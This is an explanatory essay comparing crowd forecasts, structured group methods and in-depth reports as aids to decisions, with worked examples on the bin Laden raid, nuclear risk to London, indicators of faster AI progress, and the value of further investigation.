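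The researchers scored the reports on the US intelligence agencies' own rating scale, which assesses, among other things, whether a report considers alternatives and expresses uncertainty properly. On most standards the top mark is 3, for "excellent". Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, explains that the agencies want two raters to agree on a score and a third to check it. When fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports from the SWARM tests, individual raters' scores were unreliable, but averages of several raters' scores were much more reliable. Scores in the project's dataset, *probteams*, are usually averages from at least three outside raters.

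*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compares reports that professional analysts wrote in groups on the platform with reports they wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average platform report was better than about 91% of the ordinary ones. Van Gelder also says that teams from the general public produced some of the best work in the tests.

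The effect is large, but discussion may not be the cause. If seven people write separate drafts of varying quality and a perfect judge picks the best one, it will on average be 1.35 standard deviations better than a typical draft. Real voters are less reliable, so they would need more drafts to get the same improvement. Even so, a sponsor might get much of the benefit by commissioning several short reports and developing the best.

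That works only if people can recognise the best argument. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this with 279 short written arguments that SWARM teams had produced about problems with known answers. Raters saw two arguments at a time and picked the one that was better justified.

| Share of choices that went to | Online workers | Six experts in reasoning |
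|---|---|---|
| The argument with the more accurate answer | 62% | 74% |
| A team of 10 over a team of 5 | 70% | 71% |
| A team of 21 over a team of 5 | 82% | 85% |
| A team of 21 over a team of 10 | 65% | 65% |

Larger teams wrote more convincing arguments, although there were only four to six teams of each size. More convincing arguments also tended to be more accurate, but on a probability problem that nearly every team got wrong, the experts chose the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Most people may well make the same mistake on an unprecedented question too, and a well-written report could make that mistake persuasive.

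Monash University designed its BARD system to prevent some of those mistakes. Teams drew a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of what causes what with a probability for each link, and discussed it anonymously, as in Delphi. Software then calculated what their assumptions implied. For example, a wet lawn makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on, but learning that it rained should push that probability back down. People often miss this second adjustment, which the software makes automatically.

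In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with ordinary office software. On each of three problems, the teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than the people working alone. In two earlier experiments by the same researchers, building networks improved the reasoning of people working alone, and even a little Delphi-style exchange improved the networks, which suggests that both parts of BARD helped.

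A network like this would suit Carlsmith's premises, because it would update the probabilities of the later steps after a trillion-dollar failure. But Korb and colleagues compare it to a calculator, which gives the right answer only if people enter the right numbers. Their test problems supplied the probabilities, whereas forecasters of power-seeking AI would have to choose them, which is most of the task.

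The evidence from CREATE also comes largely from the teams that built the systems. IARPA arranged an independent test of all four systems, but so many unpaid volunteers dropped out that it ended early without usable data. The problems used to test SWARM's reports supplied all the necessary information, so they didn't test whether a group is good at deciding what to look for. An analyst with a year to work should have the greatest advantage at that task.

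### Questions nobody had asked

A forecasting crowd needs someone to write the question first. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing his scenario of AI up to 2026 led him to a question nobody had asked. He had imagined huge numbers of people talking to chatbots, realised they would ask the chatbots about their feelings, and had to decide what the chatbots would say. He predicted that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that chatbots would later give more interesting answers because customers disliked the denials. He now thinks he was partly right but gave market forces too much weight. The question has held up better than his answer, since AI companies now make different choices about what their models say about themselves.

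Kokotajlo describes two other benefits of writing scenarios. Writing out each step can show that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or that the plot has a hole that can't be fixed. And people who argue about abstractions such as "fast" and "slow" AI progress often misunderstand each other, which is harder when each has written a concrete story. These benefits don't depend on the story coming true, just as readers in the American intelligence trial seem to have learned from reports whose conclusions they rejected. However, Kokotajlo is describing his own experience, and nobody knows how many scenario writers finish without finding a new question.

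Crowds can look for questions too, but the examples so far are weak. One person wrote Metaculus's question about who will solve the next Millennium problem, and the crowd only answered it. The 22 people who disagreed about AI risk searched for questions together, but found none that they expected to narrow their disagreement much.

Apart from the benefits of averaging, having more people should make it more likely that someone thinks of an important question. If each of 50 people has an independent 2% chance of thinking of it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. The organiser then has to notice it among all the others. Taking a median would discard it, because a question that only one person thought of is an outlier. SWARM's method, in which people write separately and then vote, would at least let others see it, though a strange question might not get many votes.

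Some questions also occur to people only after they have worked through several earlier steps. Kokotajlo reached his questions by imagining five years of AI development in order, and fifty people with ten minutes each would probably all have stopped at the first year. A sponsor could combine the two formats by giving a finished scenario to a large group and asking each person what it leaves out.

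## Which format serves a decision

Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability *p* of the disaster, so the precaution is worth taking when *p* is above 2%. The general rule is:

**act if *p* > cost of acting ÷ loss averted**

Suppose a crowd puts the chance of a loss of 100 at 1%, a deep report puts it at 5%, and a precaution would prevent the loss. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above a threshold, which is the precaution's cost divided by 100. The two forecasts lead to different actions only if that threshold is between 1% and 5%. If the precaution costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.1% and both forecasts favour taking it, while at a cost of 20 the threshold is 20% and neither does. In either case, the decision-maker doesn't need to know which forecast is better.

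At the 2% threshold, someone who trusts the crowd and the report equally should take the precaution. The expected loss without it is 1 if the crowd is right and 5 if the report is right. The average is 3, which is more than the precaution costs.

### The odds on bin Laden

In spring 2011, American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama had to decide whether to send in special forces. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe a March meeting at which his advisers discussed how likely bin Laden was to be there. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%. Most people said about 80%, Deputy Director of Intelligence Michael Morell said 60%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion"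 and concluded that the odds were about even.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number. If one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, someone who can't tell which urn they are drawing from should put the chance of red at 60%. Giving any other figure means treating one urn as more likely than the other. If they have reason to think the 80% urn is twice as likely, the figure is 67%.

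The estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%, so Obama seems to have given the lowest ones extra weight. If anything, they deserved less, because the lowest came from a "red team" told to doubt the evidence. The 95% from the original team's leader may also have been too high, perhaps to persuade the president to act. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to weight the estimates themselves, because analysts know better than a president which ones are credible.

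A plain average suits people who have seen the same evidence, as Morell said these advisers had. If they had seen different evidence, the average might have needed extremizing.

People often give a range to show how unsure they are. Friedman and Zeckhauser would rather they gave one probability and said how far it might move as more intelligence arrives, which they call its *responsiveness*. They invent three reports Obama could have received, each with a current probability of 70%.

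| Intelligence expected within a month | What the probability could become |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Minor evidence | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in 20) |
| Possibly proof | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 0% (15% chance) |

Suppose Obama would have ordered the raid at any probability above 55%. If nothing new was coming, his decision could not change, and waiting would only give bin Laden time to notice the surveillance. If proof might arrive, waiting would give Obama a 15% chance of avoiding a raid on the wrong house. If he was waiting for minor evidence, he would have a 25% chance of calling off the raid, but usually because the probability had slipped to 50%, just below his threshold, where calling it off would gain little. On these numbers, waiting for possible proof is worth about twice as much as waiting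 for minor evidence.

Bin Laden was in the compound, but this single outcome is only weak evidence that the 95% estimate was the best one. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that a good outcome doesn't show that the discussion behind it was sound.

The confusion probably didn't affect the decision. Obama ordered the raid while believing the odds were even, so he can't have required odds above 50%, and he would have given the same order with an estimate of 69%.

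### Whether to leave London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people wondered whether to leave big cities in case of a nuclear war. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) pooled estimates that eight forecasters with strong records made between 6 and 10 March. They put the risk of staying in London for the next month at 24 *micromorts*, or 24 chances in a million of dying. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life. For most people, the lost work and inconvenience of leaving for a month would outweigh that, so the group did not recommend it.

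The pooled figure leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. The remaining six ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. With all eight included, the geometric mean of odds would have been 3.1 micromorts, because one forecaster had put the risk at 0.0001. Leaving out the two forecasts therefore raised the pooled figure eightfold, but the advice would have been the same either way.

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-weapons researcher, gave his own estimate in a critique he prepared with Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute. Both forecasts multiply the same four steps, so we can see where they differ. The last column gives each step's share of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

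| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure is higher by | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.104% | 1.6 times | 16% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 times | 47% |
| If so, an informed resident hasn't got out | 25% | 70% | 2.8 times | 37% |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% | – | 0% |
| Risk of death | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 times | |

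The largest difference is over whether a nuclear war would spread to London. Samotsvety thought leaders would have chances to stop at each stage, and that Russia would hesitate to attack a country with nuclear weapons. Scoblic objected that this took a confident position on a question strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. He pointed out that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and that a former head of US Strategic Command had said his annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

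Samotsvety replied that uncertainty doesn't have to mean 50%. If a war could end in four ways and nobody knows which is most likely, each should get 25%. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities. If the forecaster lists several kinds of contained war, a strike on London looks unlikely, but if the only options are "contained" and "not contained", each gets 50%. This is the reference-class problem again, and forecasters can't solve it from ignorance alone.

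Much of the dispute about escaping came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic had imagined people trying to leave after nuclear war had started in Europe. Samotsvety was considering readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave, and Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance. Using Samotsvety's 25% for that step lowers Scoblic's total to about 130 micromorts, slightly above the highest of the eight original forecasts.

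Samotsvety also thought Scoblic had started from too high a yearly risk of nuclear war. He had adjusted a published figure of 0.38%, the plain average of several estimates whose geometric mean of odds was only 0.13%. The group considered these two corrections enough to explain the gap. But even the largest correction it suggested would leave Scoblic's estimate nearly twice as high as Samotsvety's, and neither correction addresses the dispute about London.

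Scoblic's original figure implies an expected loss of about a week of life. Someone who could easily work from a relative's house in the country might leave based on that estimate but stay based on Samotsvety's. The steps in Scoblic's analysis also suggest a better plan, which a resident couldn't have worked out from either total alone. He was 95% sure that conventional fighting between Russia and NATO would come before a nuclear exchange, so a resident could reasonably stay until that fighting began.

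A government would have used the same forecasts differently. If a strike on central London would kill about 1.25 million people, Samotsvety's first two steps imply about 150 expected deaths a month, and Scoblic's about 850. A measure that halved the risk would save 75 or 425 lives a month on average, and many such measures would be worthwhile on either estimate. Scoblic worried that officials who saw only "0.067%" would decide they could ignore the danger.

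By October, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a nuclear strike on London in the next one to three months at about 0.02%, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Russia did not use one, which was 84% likely if the forecast was right.

### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

A *conditional forecast* is a probability given that some other event happens or that someone takes a particular action. The threshold rule requires conditional forecasts because the loss averted depends on how much the action reduces the risk. In the opening example, the report's 5% easily justifies the precaution if the precaution eliminates the risk. If the risk would still be 3% with the precaution in place, the precaution prevents an expected loss of only 2, which equals its cost.

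The wording of these questions matters. Suppose an organiser asks how likely an attack on London is if the government orders an evacuation. Forecasters should give a high probability, because governments order evacuations when they expect an attack. A careless reader might conclude that evacuating the city is dangerous. To learn what an evacuation would do, the organiser should ask forecasters to imagine that the order comes tomorrow and that nothing else has changed.

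Forecasts that depend on events can help people prepare for a distant future. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* that scenarios and forecasts have opposite weaknesses. Scenarios cover so many possible futures that nobody can prepare for all of them, while a forecast describes only a small part of one future. They propose writing, for each scenario, a set of short-term questions whose answers would show whether the world is moving towards it.

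They apply this to four scenarios for China in 2050 from the research organisation RAND, which range from "triumphant" to "imploding". To see whether China is on the triumphant path, they suggest asking whether it will control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its television network will overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If forecasts on several such questions rise together, officials can reconsider their strategy before any of the events happens.

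How much an indicator can teach depends on how its probability differs between scenarios. Suppose an official gives the triumphant scenario a 25% chance.

| Chance of the event if China is on the triumphant path | Chance otherwise | Official's probability if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 77% | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 14% |

The event in the first row would be a dramatic sign, but there is a 97% chance that it won't happen, in which case the official will learn almost nothing. Growth above 10% was probably an indicator of this kind, since China's economy had not grown that fast for a decade. The question in the second row is more useful, because either answer would noticeably change the official's view.

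Scoblic and Tetlock prefer a varied set of questions, so that one misleading sign can't have too much influence. They also want some questions that could disprove a scenario, because people who have imagined a future tend to see signs of it everywhere. RAND and Metaculus have since developed a five-step version of the method that also involves the people who will use the forecasts (described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*).

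### What would change minds about faster AI progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested indicators for one unprecedented event, a sudden acceleration of AI progress caused by AI that does AI research. They asked eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as two years in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

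| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

This indicator would remove nearly all of the disagreement, almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' forecasts, because the experts' median hardly changed. So a laboratory director who already trusts the experts would gain little from waiting for the result, but one who trusts the superforecasters should watch for it closely.

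Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many of them already expected this to happen by 2027, so seeing it happen couldn't change their minds much.

The indicator was much less helpful for predicting how a faster pace would affect society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. An official who would act at a probability of 2% might still get opposite advice from the two groups after seeing AI research speed up.

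The study was a small pilot, and METR warns that some of its medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That estimate is relevant evidence, but it covers only one company and is below a threefold acceleration.

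### Whether officials use the numbers

Analysts rarely used the forecasts from the classified American prediction market. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or the public tournament that ran alongside it. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its existence. None knew of any attempt to include the tournament's methods of polling forecasters in finished reports.

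| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The bureaucratic problem was partly that nobody owned the market. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders said their job was to develop new methods, not to run finished ones. Analysts also had little to gain from using it. The market gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior one's, and some interviewees thought managers feared a record of their mistakes.

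One interviewee said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. By the threshold rule, that is true unless the threshold lies between the two. The market's questions made such cases hard to find because its operators seldom started from a choice an official faced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* similarly argues that earlier tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle at the expense of relevance to policy.

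Many interviewees thought that having one senior official ask for the forecasts would solve much of the problem. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

Most of the interviewees came through the researchers' contacts in forecasting, so they may have been too ready to blame the bureaucracy. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, a consultant's essay, calls the emphasis on these obstacles self-serving. The consultant often meets leaders who are enthusiastic about such projects and still usually advises against them.

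American forecasting programmes have seldom lasted. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, list 14 that started between 1994 and 2021. Eleven had closed by the time they wrote, and the classified market had also lost its funding. One market closed in 2003, the year it launched, after a public controversy about betting on national security. Many of the others were research projects that may never have been meant to last, so closing them wasn't a failure in itself. But Ciocca and colleagues say some lacked a clear intended user and put too little effort into communicating with potential users.

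They considered Britain's Cosmic Bazaar a more promising model. The government launched this forecasting tournament for officials in April 2020, and it had about 2,000 forecasters by early 2023, according to INFER (2023), its American counterpart. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier for a crowd-forecasting platform. But *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, reports that Britain has closed its internal market.

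The former adviser worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says that a minister's staff would probably send back a memo containing a raw percentage as too technical. Officials often wanted help choosing which risks to consider before they wanted probabilities. In the adviser's view, numbers are most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart and have to explain why. The Swift Centre runs workshops of this kind and has competed with forecasting platforms for funding, so the author has an interest in the argument. Still, the 2011 discussion about bin Laden fits the argument. The numbers from the president's advisers revealed a disagreement that words such as "probably" would have hidden, but nobody helped the president use it.

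### Bare numbers and persuasive stories

A common complaint about crowd forecasts is that nobody can question a bare number. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said that readers struggled to interpret the crowd's probabilities without the reasons behind them. Another tended to discount forecasts whose method was hard to follow.

A reader can follow every step of a report's argument and still come away with the wrong probability. Scoblic and Tetlock note that people may consider a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause, although it can't be. An official who reads one vivid report may therefore take a precaution that the evidence doesn't justify.

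A report without numbers can also be hard to question. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that when American intelligence analysts call an event "remote", the chance could be one in ten or one in a million. A reader who would act only if the chance were above 2% can't tell from that word whether to act, and a critic can't show that the estimate was wrong.

Publishing the steps along with the number, as Samotsvety did, largely answers both complaints. It takes more work than publishing only a median, but much less than a year-long report.

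### What the answer costs

Samotsvety's forecasters needed five days. A full scenario project usually takes three or four months, according to RANE's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015). One survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers several questions and takes about 250 hours of the experts' time, or $25,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. A year of one analyst's work is about 1,700 hours, or $170,000 at the same rate, not counting reviewers. The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report was part of a $231,000 contract.

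These figures understate the cost of crowds because they leave out software, recruitment and writing the questions. The former Treasury adviser says funders have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting platforms and large research reports that few decision-makers read. A platform can spread its costs over thousands of questions, but that is little help to a sponsor who needs only one answer.

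A commenter on the adviser's essay, who worked as an analyst for over a decade, thinks that spending more than about $100,000 on a forecast improves its quality very little and mainly adds to the pressure on the client to believe the result. The commenter found that experienced clients cared less about the published number than about the chance to question the forecaster and see what happened when an assumption changed.

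The threshold rule can show how much an investigation is worth. Suppose the loss in the opening example is $100 million and the precaution costs $2 million. The crowd's forecast is 1%, an earlier report's is 5%, and the sponsor trusts them equally. Without further research, the sponsor takes the precaution and pays $2 million. If a new investigation could establish which forecast was right, half the time the sponsor would skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $1 million. The average cost would fall to $1.5 million, so the investigation is worth at most $500,000.

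| How often the investigation picks the right forecast | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Always | $500,000 |
| 90% of the time | $300,000 |
| 80% of the time | $100,000 |
| 75% of the time or less | Nothing |

If the analyst would pick the right forecast 75% of the time, the investigation is worthless. Even if the analyst sided with the crowd, the sponsor would still put the risk at 2% or more, so skipping the precaution would never save money. A year of the analyst's time is worth $170,000 only if the analyst would pick the right forecast at least 84% of the time. Few sponsors could be that confident in an analyst on an unprecedented question.

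The analyst might do more good by looking for a cheaper precaution, which a crowd asked only for a probability cannot suggest. If one that cost $500,000 worked just as well, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and both forecasts would justify taking it. The sponsor would save $1.5 million, three times what it would save by learning for certain which forecast was right.
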